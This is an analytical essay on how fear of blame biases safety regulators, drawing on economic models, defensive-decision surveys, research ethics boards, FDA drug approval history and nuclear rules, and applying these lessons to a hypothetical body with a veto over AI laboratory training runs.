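Suppose that half of all regulators are able and read the evidence correctly 90% of the time, while the other half are weak and do so 60% of the time. If everyone follows the evidence, a tough decision that proves right raises the chance that the regulator is able from 50% to 60%, and one that proves wrong cuts it to 20%. A generous decision reveals nothing about ability, so the chance stays at 50%. A weak regulator who is tough can expect that chance to average 44%, so generosity is safer. An able one can expect 56%, and so is willing to be tough.

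Weak regulators won't always be generous. If they were, toughness would prove ability, and they would want to be tough too. In equilibrium, if reputation matters enough, they follow the evidence some of the time and are generous the rest of the time. There is no bias if the quality of a decision always becomes known, or if it never does.

Leaver tested this with data on 99 electric utilities in 39 American states from 1982 to 1990. A commissioner with a long term has less reason to worry about the next job, so longer terms should produce more reviews when costs are falling. If companies were bribing regulators, longer terms should produce fewer reviews, because the two sides would have more time to build trust.

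The results favour the first explanation. In the five states that changed the length of the term, mostly by cutting it, the share of utilities facing a new review fell from 64% in 1982 to 5% in 1990. In 24 states that kept long terms, it fell from 57% to 25%. The difference between the two falls is only weakly significant, but regressions on the full data support it. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the chance of a review by about 12 percentage points after the sharpest falls in costs, and had no effect after the sharpest rises. Longer terms were also associated with slightly lower household prices.

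This is indirect evidence about blame. Commissioners with longer terms may have learned their job better, and Leaver could not fully rule this out. The records also don't consistently show whether the company or the commission asked for a review.

*The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) studies a similar problem inside an organisation. Managers often check an official's work only after a client complains. Clients complain when officials wrongly refuse them something, but not when officials wrongly grant it. A guilty suspect, for example, does not report the police officer who failed to arrest him. Officials who fear an investigation therefore have a reason to give clients what they want.

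An organisation can respond by ignoring some justified complaints and by checking more of the cases that nobody has complained about. Both make it safer for an official to refuse a client. The organisation can also let officials take longer than they otherwise should, because they are more willing to refuse a client when they are sure they are right. In Prendergast's model, these responses are the best the organisation can do, even though they look like bad management.

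He also explains why the problem is so common. Organisations have officials decide because clients can't be trusted to ask only for what they should have, and in those cases the clients' complaints are unreliable too.

### When the client is a laboratory

A safety body fits this description closely. It exists because the laboratory might want to go ahead with runs it should not, and the same bias would affect the laboratory's complaints. Its staff would protest when the body stopped a run but never when it cleared one too easily. Both models therefore predict too little caution. In Leaver's model, the less able members would clear runs to avoid exposing their judgement, and in Prendergast's, members would do so to avoid an investigation.

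The laboratory's protests increase *f*, the blame weight on a halt. The team that wanted to train the model knows what it has lost, unlike the people the model would have helped. Drug regulators sometimes face similar organised pressure from patients. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* describes such cases as rare, but in a laboratory they would be routine. If protests raised *f* from 0.1 to 2, the halt threshold would rise to about 2%, twice the right level.

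The models leave out accidents. In Leaver's model, the company can keep a wrongly generous decision secret. A serious AI accident, however, exposes a mistaken clearance even if nobody complains. A mistaken halt usually stays hidden, even if the laboratory publishes its test results and argues that the run was safe. Leaver finds that when only the quality of generous decisions becomes known, the bias reverses and regulators are too tough. Prendergast assumes that an investigation always finds the truth, but no investigation of a halted run could do that.

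The direction of the bias therefore depends on how soon and how clearly harm would come to light. If a model would fail publicly within weeks, the officials have good reason to fear clearing it. If a thief might copy its weights and use them years later, the harm could be hard to trace back to the clearance, and the laboratory's protests would be the more immediate worry. Most clearances of risky runs also end without an accident (199 out of 200 at a risk of 0.5%), while the laboratory could protest every halt.

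### How common defensive decisions are

In a defensive decision, someone deliberately chooses an option that is worse for the organisation but safer for themselves. *C. Y. A.* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration and asked how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5. Four in five managers reported at least one, and 17% said at least half of their decisions were defensive.

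The managers received the invitation through their superiors, some of whom may not have passed it on, and then chose whether to take part. Artinger and colleagues consider their figures conservative because people tend to underreport such behaviour. But managers with a grievance may have been keener to answer.

In a survey, managers whose teams looked for someone to blame after a failure reported more defensive decisions. Defensive decisions had a moderate negative correlation (−0.31) with a constructive approach to failure, but it is unclear from the survey which caused the other. All the measured factors together explained only about 13% of the variation. Managers whose work was directly influenced by elected politicians reported about as many defensive decisions as the rest.

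Nearly 300 managers gave usable examples. Avoiding conflict was the most common theme, at 35%, followed by giving in to pressure from superiors, at 19%. One manager kept a senior colleague on the team to avoid a confrontation, although he expected this to seriously damage the team's work. These managers were protecting themselves from the people around them, often by making a choice that wasn't the cautious one. Similarly, a member of a safety body might privately think a training run is too dangerous but clear it to avoid a fight with the laboratory's director.

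In a newer experiment, *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) gave scenarios to 315 managers. The managers made significantly more defensive choices when authentic leadership was low and so was psychological safety, meaning a shared belief that people can admit mistakes and take risks without punishment. Either one was enough to offset the lack of the other. The researchers also estimated that defensive decisions cost one organisation opportunities worth 10.8% of its annual revenue, though they call this a first estimate. Both studies show that defensive decisions are common, but neither involved a regulator with a veto, so they don't show which way a safety body would lean.

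### Which choice counts as doing nothing

People often judge harm from an action more severely than equal or greater harm from a failure to act, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a child with a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. The vaccine would be the safer choice if it killed fewer than 10 in 10,000, but most people demanded a much lower figure. Reluctant participants accepted about 5 on average, so they treated one death from the vaccine as about as bad as two from the flu. Some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

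People were more reluctant to vaccinate a child when only children in a risk group could die from the vaccine and no test could show whether the child belonged to that group, even though the overall risk was the same. This could matter to a safety body, because its members will often know that a test that does not yet exist could in principle settle the question.

Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether the vaccination studies show a preference for omissions, or any bias at all. Ritov and Baron themselves found that people preferred action when they saw the decision-maker as responsible for those affected, and the members of a safety body would have that responsibility.

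In later experiments in *Reference points and omission bias*, by Baron and Ritov, subjects always judged an act that led to the worse outcome more harshly than an omission that led to it. The difference shrank or reversed when the outcome was the better one. *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1995) varied what people knew about the option not taken. In a case about a factory, subjects preferred changing the production process to leaving it alone, until they learned that leaving it alone would have turned out even better. After an accident, people know that a halt would have been better, so they would probably judge the clearance more harshly.

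The laboratory's default rule determines whether halting or clearing a training run counts as the omission. If runs need the body's approval, it can halt one simply by not signing, so omission bias pushes it towards halts. If runs proceed unless the body stops them, it can clear one by doing nothing, so the bias pushes it towards clearances.

If people blame officials twice as much for harm they cause by acting as for harm they allow by not acting, roughly the ratio among the reluctant vaccinators, the choice of rule could change the threshold considerably. For the body with *f* at a tenth of *a* and a threshold of 0.1%, an approval-first rule would double *a* and lower the threshold to 0.05%, while the opposite rule would double *f* and raise it to 0.2%. The same officials with the same evidence would therefore use a threshold four times higher under the second rule. However, people in all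 of these experiments were responding to hypothetical cases, and trained officials who make similar decisions every month may behave differently.

### Research ethics boards

Like a safety body that can veto AI training, the research ethics boards at universities and hospitals work inside the institutions whose projects they can stop. In the United States, these boards are usually called institutional review boards, and they must approve most studies on people before the studies begin. They spread in the 1970s after a series of scandals, including studies in which researchers injected patients with cancer cells or infected disabled children with hepatitis.

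Simon Whitney, a physician and lawyer, criticises the boards in his book *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023), but thinks they worked fairly well for about 25 years. In the late 1990s, Congress pressured the federal officials who supervised the boards, and over the next few years those officials suspended research at about a dozen leading centres, often for what he considers trivial infractions. In the best-known case, Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died in 2001 after inhaling a chemical in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, and the government suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people.

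A board that approved one bad study now risked closing down hundreds of good ones. The blame weight *a* had risen sharply, while *f* had not changed, and the boards became much more demanding. For a study of how bacteria pass between people's skin, one board wanted the consent form to warn about AIDS, which does not spread that way, and smallpox, which has been eradicated. Another wanted patients to read a four-page form while having a heart attack.

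The boards also show how much it matters which activities a veto covers. Doctors could choose between two accepted treatments without asking a board. But if they wanted to record the results systematically to find out which treatment was better, this counted as research and needed approval, even when it put patients in no extra danger.

Delays in medical research can cause deaths because patients wait longer for better treatments. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who reviewed Whitney's book in 2023, guessed that the American boards cause between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths a year and prevent only a handful. Nobody has measured the effect directly, since that would require knowing how much sooner treatments would have arrived without the boards.

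Defenders can reply that the number of lives saved is just as uncertain. If researchers know that a board will reject an abusive study, they won't propose it, and no record will show that the board prevented anything. Volunteers may also be more willing to take part in research when they trust that someone has checked it. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) count the boards among the vetoes that have constrained dangerous technologies, and want universities to adopt similar vetoes over military uses of AI. These vetoes would apply only when a case crosses a predefined threshold, and could be appealed.

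The strongest defence of the veto comes from Whitney's own account. The boards had the same veto for a quarter of a century and worked reasonably well, so the veto alone can't explain what went wrong. The difference was the penalty for approving a study that went badly. That penalty also fell on the whole university, so the university, which would naturally have pushed the boards to approve studies, pushed them to be cautious instead. The laboratory that hosts a safety body could change in the same way. Its leaders might protest against every halt until the member governments threatened to close the whole laboratory after an accident. The leaders might then want the body to be as strict as possible.

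### Several vetoes in a row

Medical studies run at several hospitals used to need approval from each hospital's board. Since 2020, most federally funded studies of this kind in the United States have needed approval from only one board. The change reduces delay and makes rejection less likely, for reasons Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz set out in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986).

Sah and Stiglitz compared two ways of arranging fallible reviewers. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a polyarchy, it goes ahead if any one of them does. Hierarchies accept fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones. If three reviewers judge independently and each passes 90% of good projects, a hierarchy passes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73% of them. Hastings-Woodhouse's four checkpoints would pass about 66% at the same rate. More than a quarter of good projects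 can therefore be lost even if no single reviewer is overcautious.

Whether this is too many depends on how many runs are dangerous. Suppose each reviewer also passes 40% of the dangerous runs, so three reviewers in a row pass only 6.4%. The table gives the expected result per 100 proposed runs, with *B* = 1 and *L* = 100.

| Vetoes in a row | One run in 100 is dangerous | One run in 1,000 is dangerous |
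|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | +90 |
| One | +49 | +86 |
| Two | +64 | +79 |
| Three | +66 | +72 |
| Four | +62 | +65 |

Three vetoes are best when one run in 100 is dangerous. When only one in 1,000 is dangerous, the laboratory would do better with no veto than with these reviewers. It could also look for more accurate reviewers, which would help in both cases.

The calculated losses are too high if the reviewers rely on the same evidence. Three reviewers who read the same test report will often make the same mistake, so they will pass more than 73% of the good runs but catch fewer of the dangerous ones. A team can also answer a reviewer's objections and try again, in which case the refusal only delays the run.

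A reviewer who expects two colleagues to check the same run can also safely be more lenient than a sole reviewer. Fear of blame could prevent this, because after an accident critics can blame all three reviewers for approving the run, and "the others approved it too" may be a weak excuse. Each reviewer then has as much reason to be strict as a sole reviewer would.

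## What drug approval shows

Critics of safety vetoes take most of their evidence from the FDA, which has had the power to keep new drugs off the American market since 1938. Economists have been measuring the harm done by that power for half a century, and the agency has publicly made both kinds of mistake, approving harmful drugs and holding back useful ones.

### From thalidomide to the 1962 amendments

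The 1938 law required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but it let sales begin unless the FDA objected within 60 days, which the agency could extend to 180. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew the drug because doctors had linked it to severe deformities in babies whose mothers had taken it. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. In the United States, where Merrell had given it to more than 1,000 doctors for experimental use, the FDA later counted 17 affected children.

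Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on high drug prices and exaggerated claims since 1959, but his bill might well have failed without thalidomide. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments became law in October 1962. They required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to get the FDA's approval before selling it. Previously, a drug could go on sale unless the FDA stopped it. The amendments also removed the time limit on the FDA's decision and let the agency change or stop clinical tests at any point.

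President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal for holding up the approval of thalidomide, so an official can win credit for a delay. But people could see she was right only because other countries had sold the drug. If every regulator had refused it, thalidomide would have looked like a useful sedative that timid officials were keeping from the public.

### Peltzman's estimate

The best-known attempt to measure the harm done by the new law is *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, by the economist Sam Peltzman (1973). Peltzman counted drugs with an active ingredient never before sold in the United States. Companies introduced 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

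Peltzman estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the 1962 amendments. He built a simple model in which companies develop more new drugs when the market is growing, fitted it to prescription sales and spending on doctors from 1948 to 1962, and projected it forward. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, 25 more than companies actually introduced. Peltzman attributed the whole gap to the amendments.

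He then estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients beyond their price. One year's new drugs gave patients a surplus of about $52 million a year before the law and $10 million after it. Patients keep using a drug for many years, so he treated the $42 million difference as a permanent yearly loss. At a discount rate of 10%, that loss comes to $420 million for each year's missing drugs.

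The law was supposed to save patients from wasting money on drugs that did not work, so he subtracted that saving from its costs. If patients and doctors had been buying useless drugs before 1962, sales of those drugs should have fallen as people found out. But new drugs from 1960 to 1962 had about 8% of their markets after one year and the same share after four, and their relative prices fell only a little. He estimated the waste at $0.4 million in a drug's first year. His final estimate was a net loss of $330 million to $400 million a year, which he compared to a tax of 5–10% on all prescriptions.

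The estimate has two serious weaknesses. First, Peltzman left drug safety out of this paper, so the estimate includes no benefit from preventing another disaster like thalidomide. At $400 million a year, the law would pay for itself by preventing one disaster a decade that would have harmed 10,000 American children, assuming the public valued preventing each case at $400,000 in the money of the time. It is hard to say whether the amendments prevented anything on that scale, since Kelsey had stopped thalidomide under the old law.

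The second is the assumption that patients and doctors learn within four years whether a drug works. After 1962 the FDA also reviewed older drugs, and by 1974 it had removed more than 700 products from the market because nobody could show that they were effective. Doctors had prescribed some of them for years. In the 1940s and 1950s many doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage. Controlled trials found that it did not work, and in 1971 researchers linked it to vaginal cancer in the women's daughters. But Peltzman checked his result against the choices of hospitals and expert panels, which suggested that fewer than one new drug in ten was ineffective both before and after the law. Most of the 700 products were probably not new active ingredients, so both findings could be right.

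According to an essay on the Cato Institute's website, policy experts gave an "exceedingly chilly" reception to early attempts to settle whether the FDA was too strict. If that is accurate, even a published estimate of the lost benefit did little to hold officials accountable for it.

### Britain as a comparison

New drugs became scarcer in other countries too. At a Senate hearing in August 1974, Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, presented figures for the United States, England, France and Germany. According to the record in the U.S. Senate's *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1973-74* (1974), he argued that the decline was worldwide and could not have a single national cause. He pointed out that the American decline began in the late 1950s, before the amendments. Peltzman's own data show the same timing. Companies introduced 63 new drugs in 1959 and only 27 just before the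 amendments passed. In his model, weak demand accounts for that fall.

Other things changed around 1962 as well. Chemists may have already made the easiest discoveries, and safety tests became more elaborate. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and drug companies. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that the number of adventurous new drugs would have fallen even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing" for two years.

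Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, criticise Peltzman for attributing the effect of all these changes to the law. They used Britain as a comparison to separate the law's effect from the rest. British companies faced the same scientific problems and the same scare, but Britain did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. The table shows how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced at home for every $10 million it spent on research, in 1963 dollars.

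| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 1962–66 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 1966–70 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 1970–74 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

By the late 1960s, research productivity had fallen about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Grabowski and colleagues assumed that without the amendments, American productivity would have fallen at the British rate. On that assumption, they estimated that regulation multiplied the cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3 and accounted for more than a third of the total increase.

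The British figures include only two years before 1962, which is little evidence of a trend. The comparison may also understate the effect of the American rules, because British companies designed many drugs with the American market in mind and so had to meet those rules too. The last row supports the case against regulation. After Britain began to require proof of effectiveness, its productivity fell by 58%, compared with 26% in the United States.

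The law therefore probably reduced the number of new drugs, though by less than Peltzman thought. But this drop is weak evidence that fear of blame made officials overcautious. Congress required companies to prove effectiveness, and officials would have had to enforce that even if they had no fear for their careers. Companies also abandoned many drugs before the FDA had anything to refuse. The time the agency took to review applications comes closer to measuring its officials' own caution. It rose from about 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, although longer applications and a shortage of staff could explain much of the increase.

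### The drug lag

In a 1973 comparison, William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, counted 180 new drugs that had reached the United States or Britain between 1962 and 1971. Doctors could prescribe 82 of them in both countries, 77 only in Britain and 21 only in the United States. He called the American delay a "drug lag".

A count like this doesn't measure how much the missing drugs mattered. Schmidt told the U.S. Senate that 590 drugs sold in at least one of five other countries were not on sale in the United States, but that England had only 32% of them and no single country had more than 48%. He said that most duplicated treatments Americans already had, and that only one was a breakthrough, a bone-disease hormone that the FDA was about to approve. He admitted that some others were more convenient or had a better balance of benefit and risk.

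Schmidt was defending his own agency, the FDA, which had rated the drugs itself. By its ratings, important new drugs had arrived at a roughly constant rate since the mid-1950s. Grabowski and colleagues reply that there is no agreed list of important drugs, and that most academic lists show a decline. New drugs' share of sales also fell. Those introduced in 1957–61 made up 20% of the market at the end of that period, while those introduced in 1967–71 made up only 5.5%.

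The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, later accepted part of Wardell's complaint. Its report *FDA Drug Approval* (1980) found that approval took 20 months on average, of which the FDA was responsible for 17. Other countries had approved some important drugs faster.

The lag has since reversed, at least for review times. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2012) compared the drugs that the FDA, the European Medicines Agency and Health Canada approved from 2001 to 2010. The median first review took 303 days at the FDA, 366 in Europe and 352 in Canada. Of the drugs approved in both the United States and Europe, 64% reached the United States first, as did 86% of those approved in both the United States and Canada.

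These figures leave out refused drugs, and companies often apply first in the United States because prices are higher there. A fast agency could still demand too much evidence. But the FDA had kept its veto and its duty to judge effectiveness, so neither makes a long lag inevitable. Since 1992 companies have paid fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and it has had target dates for finishing reviews.

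### How many people died waiting for beta-blockers?

The most serious charge against the FDA is that its delays killed people. Critics often cite beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart. Several were on sale in Europe in the early 1970s, when American doctors had only one, propranolol.

At the 1974 hearing, Senator Gaylord Nelson read out the FDA's reasons for holding back two of the missing drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. Practolol had caused cancer in animals, oxprenolol had a similar structure, and two expert committees wanted more tests. Patients who could not take propranolol could get the others in an emergency. Murray Weiner, a drug company executive, answered that practolol had caused cancer only in one peculiar strain of animals, and that tests of oxprenolol itself had found no problems. He said the emergency arrangement "borders on useless" for public health, because far more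 people would have benefited from the drugs than would ever use it.

A large trial in 1975 suggested that practolol reduced deaths among people who had survived a heart attack, and Wardell estimated that it could save 10,000 American lives a year. But by then British doctors had found that practolol could damage the eyes and cause dangerous scarring in the abdomen, and its manufacturer withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s. The FDA had kept practolol off the market for a reason unrelated to these side effects.

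Other beta-blockers turned out to be safer, and the benefit was real. In a Norwegian trial published in April 1981, 98 of 945 heart attack survivors died while taking timolol, compared with 152 of 939 on a placebo. The FDA approved timolol for these patients that November.

The number of deaths one attributes to the FDA depends mostly on the date from which one counts the delay. At Wardell's figure of 10,000 lives a year, the delay caused about 60,000 deaths if the agency should have acted on the 1975 trial, but about 6,000 if it was right to wait for the Norwegian trial. Both totals rest on the assumption that American doctors would have prescribed the drug at once to nearly everyone who could benefit.

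Henry Miller's estimates for other drugs are harder to check because NCPA, which reports them, gives no calculations. He claims that a delay of more than three years for misoprostol, a drug against stomach bleeding, caused 8,000 to 15,000 deaths a year, and that the wait for streptokinase, which dissolves clots in the heart's arteries, may have caused more than 10,000 a year.

### Schmidt's remark about Congress

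The classic evidence that blame caused such delays comes from Schmidt himself. He said he could not find a single case in which a congressional committee had investigated the FDA for failing to approve a drug, while the hearings criticising its approvals were too many to count. He thought agency staff could hardly miss the message.

This appears to come from a speech to the National Press Club in Washington on 29 October 1974, from which Grabowski and colleagues quote another passage, though writers often present it as testimony to Congress. Schmidt was exaggerating, and as the head of an agency under attack from Congress he had a reason to. Ten weeks before the speech, he had testified at a hearing that dealt partly with the failure to approve drugs. Senator Edward Kennedy opened it with both complaints, that the FDA's "go slow policies" deprived Americans of treatments and that unsafe drugs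 still reached the market. By 1980 a House subcommittee had received the GAO report on slow approvals.

The same hearing produced evidence of pressure in the opposite direction. Ten FDA employees and one former employee, most of them doctors who reviewed applications, told the senators that their managers questioned their judgement only when they recommended refusing a drug. All had since moved to other work, and they felt the agency was wasting their skills. Prendergast's model of complaining clients would predict this pattern of questioning. But Kennedy's staff had picked the witnesses, and Schmidt replied that any manager asks more questions when people disagree.

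Richard Crout, who ran the FDA's drug bureau, rejected the charge that he favoured approvals. He said no responsible manager wanted "another thalidomide weighing on our consciences". He also said that the FDA's procedure in the 1960s had favoured refusals, because a junior official could sign a refusal but an approval needed the commissioner's signature. Companies appealed refusals to the commissioner, so reviewers could expect trouble from their superiors for refusing a drug. The commissioner could expect trouble from Congress for signing an approval. By 1974 the same senior official signed both approvals and refusals.

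Miller gives the most direct account of fear of blame. In the early 1980s, his team at the FDA reviewed human insulin made by genetically modified bacteria and was ready to approve it four months after the application arrived. The average review at the time took more than two and a half years. According to *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, his supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. The FDA approved the insulin in October 1982, about five months after the application, so the fear of blame that critics describe delayed the drug by only a few weeks in this case.

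### A different standard for each disease

A drug usually has to pass a statistical test before the FDA approves it. By convention, the test gives a drug with no effect a 2.5% chance of passing, whether the disease is fatal or mild. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat ask what that chance should be for each disease.

Isakov and colleagues used Bayesian decision analysis, which assigns a number to the harm from each mistake and looks for the trial design with the lowest expected harm. If the FDA approves a useless drug, patients suffer side effects for no benefit, and if it refuses a drug that works, they go on suffering from the disease. A wrong refusal does more harm when the disease is deadlier and has fewer existing treatments. The researchers took the relative harms from a national study of how much death and disability each disease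 causes.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, half of all drugs in trials are effective, and each trial is large enough to detect an effective drug 80% of the time under the usual standard of evidence. The best standard then depends on how the harm of approving an ineffective drug compares with the harm of rejecting an effective one.

| Harm of a wrong approval, relative to a wrong refusal | Best chance of passing for a useless drug | Effective drugs refused |
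|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 28% | 1% |
| Equal | 8% | 8% |
| Five times | 2.4% | 20% |
| Ten times | 1.3% | 28% |

The usual standard suits a disease for which a wrong approval is about five times as bad as a wrong refusal. If the two mistakes are equally harmful but officials expect ten times as much blame for a wrong approval, they will use the table's last row instead of its second, and refuse 28% of effective drugs instead of 8%.

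The published calculations give a similar spread. In the working-paper version, the best figure for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, is 27.9%, so the usual 2.5% is far too strict. The best figure for prostate cancer, which many men live with for years, is about 1.2%, so 2.5% is too lax.

This pattern is more likely to come from researchers applying one statistical convention to every disease than from fear of blame. Fear of blame should make the standard too strict for nearly every disease, but the analysis finds it too strict for some and too lenient for others.

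The results depend on what companies submit. If only one drug in ten worked, instead of half, the best figure in the first row of the table would drop from 28% to about 9%. A looser standard might itself reduce the share of drugs that work, because companies could make money by testing weaker ones. The FDA also doesn't apply the convention mechanically. It has often asked for two successful trials, which gives a useless drug only one chance in 1,600 of passing, yet it has approved many cancer drugs based on a single trial without a control group.

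In an abstract on the ethics of the problem, Chaudhuri and Lo add that nobody knows quite how regulators weigh the two errors, which encourages criticism from whichever group dislikes a decision. If an agency published its weights, critics would at least have something definite to dispute. The FDA has moved a little way towards the method with its draft guidance on Bayesian trials. In *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), a blog post, statisticians approve of the way the guidance treats earlier evidence as information rather than as personal belief. The agency would still have to decide how bad each mistake is, which is the other half of the calculation.

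### When patients organise

The blame argument holds only if the people who lose from a refusal stay silent. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, tested something close to this in "Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval" (2002), using the time the FDA took to review 450 drugs between 1977 and 2000. Reviews were shorter for drugs treating diseases that had more media coverage and whose richest patient organisation had more money.

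If Carpenter is right, the blame weight on forgone benefits varies by disease, from high for a famous disease with a wealthy charity to close to zero for an obscure one. But the diseases with rich organisations and press coverage may also be the serious ones, for which the agency ought to hurry, and a shorter review is not necessarily a better one.

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter argues that the FDA mainly protects its reputation, which it can damage by approving a dangerous drug and looking incompetent, or by making a dying patient wait and looking heartless. Doctors, companies, patients and politicians all watch the agency and want different things from it. He also stresses that an approval is hard to reverse, so some of the delay that critics blame on fear is probably justified.

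AIDS is the best-known case of patients protesting against slow drug approval. In the first large trial of the drug AZT, 19 of 137 patients on a placebo died, compared with one of 145 on AZT. The FDA approved AZT in March 1987, less than four months after the application. Activists still thought the agency was far too slow with other drugs, and in October 1988 more than 1,000 of them surrounded its headquarters. In 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an indirect sign of benefit, such as a blood test result, and confirm the benefit later.

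Even then, according to *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, officials did not face extreme pressure. The patients were unusual in that many were young and well organised, and they knew they would die without a new drug. But accelerated approval outlasted the protests, and companies later used it for many cancer drugs.

### Two approvals that went wrong

The painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved in 1999, shows how much harm approving an unsafe drug can do. A trial in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on an older painkiller. The FDA added a warning to the label only in 2002, and Merck kept selling the drug until September 2004, when another trial confirmed the danger. About 20 million Americans had taken it. David Graham, an FDA safety officer, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease.

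The Senate held a hearing within weeks, as Schmidt would have predicted. But fear of such a hearing had not made the agency act quickly. The agency had limited powers over drugs already on sale until Congress extended them in 2007. Fear of blame can also keep a dangerous drug on sale, because officials who approved it may be reluctant to withdraw it and invite questions about their original decision.

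Aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, shows what can happen when patients ask for a drug that may not work. Its manufacturer, Biogen, stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed bound to fail, then reported that further data from one of them showed a small benefit. In November 2020, ten of the FDA's eleven outside advisers judged that this trial was not enough to show that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. Patient groups still campaigned for approval. In June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval because the drug removed a brain protein that may contribute to the disease.

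Three advisers resigned in protest at the approval. Two House committees investigated it and published a critical report, Medicare refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024. Congress was still more interested in an approval than in a refusal, but officials who cared only about avoiding such an investigation would have followed their advisers and rejected the drug.

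### Refusals and reversals since 2025

Recent decisions have been less predictable. In July 2025 the FDA asked Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys, its gene therapy for a fatal muscle disease in boys, after two patients who could no longer walk died of liver failure. Ten days later it allowed treatment to resume for boys who could still walk. It has since limited the approval to those boys and added its strongest warning. In May 2025 it refused to approve elamipretide, a drug for an extremely rare heart and muscle disease, but in September it granted accelerated approval. In February 2026 it declined to review Moderna's new flu vaccine, then reversed that decision about a week later.

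In each case a company, and usually a group of families, knew exactly what it stood to lose and complained at once. The reversals do not prove that the first decisions were overcautious. Elevidys had killed patients, and in 2024 a senior official had overruled the agency's own reviewers to approve it for more people. An agency that gives way to whoever complains loudest can be both too cautious and too permissive, sometimes with the same drug.

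The FDA has also deliberately made approval faster. In June 2025 it announced vouchers for drugs that serve national priorities, promising a decision within one or two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. In February 2026 its leaders said that they would normally ask for one main trial, with supporting evidence, rather than two. A useless drug's chance of passing by luck would rise from one in 1,600 to one in 40, before the agency looks at the supporting evidence. A regulator that would do anything to avoid a wrong approval would be unlikely to make these changes.

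### What remains of the blame argument

Crout's worry about another thalidomide and the excuse Miller's supervisor gave are strong evidence that officials think about blame. Congress has also continued to investigate bad approvals more readily than bad refusals. But no study has measured how many drugs the FDA refused or delayed to avoid blame. Peltzman and Grabowski measured the effect of a law, and the estimates of deaths depend on a judgment about when the evidence should have convinced the agency.

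The argument is weakest where a drug already exists and patients know they need it. They can count the months of delay, and officials have repeatedly given way to them. It is much stronger for drugs that companies never develop because the tests would cost too much. The patients those drugs would have helped have no application to support or refusal to protest. If Peltzman was even half right, most of the loss after 1962 came from drugs that were never developed.

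## What nuclear regulation shows

Reactors that are never built, like drugs that are never developed, leave little trace. Critics blame safety officials for many of these missing reactors, especially in the United States, where utilities stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s. Their complaint is mainly about how much officials demanded before approving a plant, because officials almost never refused one. The first time a federal licensing board denied a plant an operating licence was in January 1984. The plant was Byron, a nearly finished one in Illinois, and its owner won the licence on appeal later that year.

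### A dose with no safe level

Most countries base their radiation rules on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, however small the dose. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), the final report of a taskforce that advised the British prime minister, gives the usual estimate that each millisievert, a unit of radiation dose, raises a person's chance of eventually dying of cancer by about 0.005 percentage points. The average person in Britain receives 2.7 millisieverts a year, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08.

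The model is hard to check at such low doses, because any extra cancers would be too few to detect among the ordinary ones. Some critics think there is a safe level of radiation. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most countries follow, keeps the model but admits that the effects of low doses are uncertain, and it warns against adding up tiny doses across many people to predict deaths. A 2025 American executive order signalled a move away from the model.

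If the model is right, every reduction in dose has some value, so a second rule is needed to decide how much to spend on each one. Under international standards, operators should keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", and British law has a close equivalent, "as low as reasonably practicable". A British operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. In practice, according to Fingleton, this has meant spending up to ten times the value of the benefit where the risk is only just tolerable, and about the same as the benefit where the risk is already very low.

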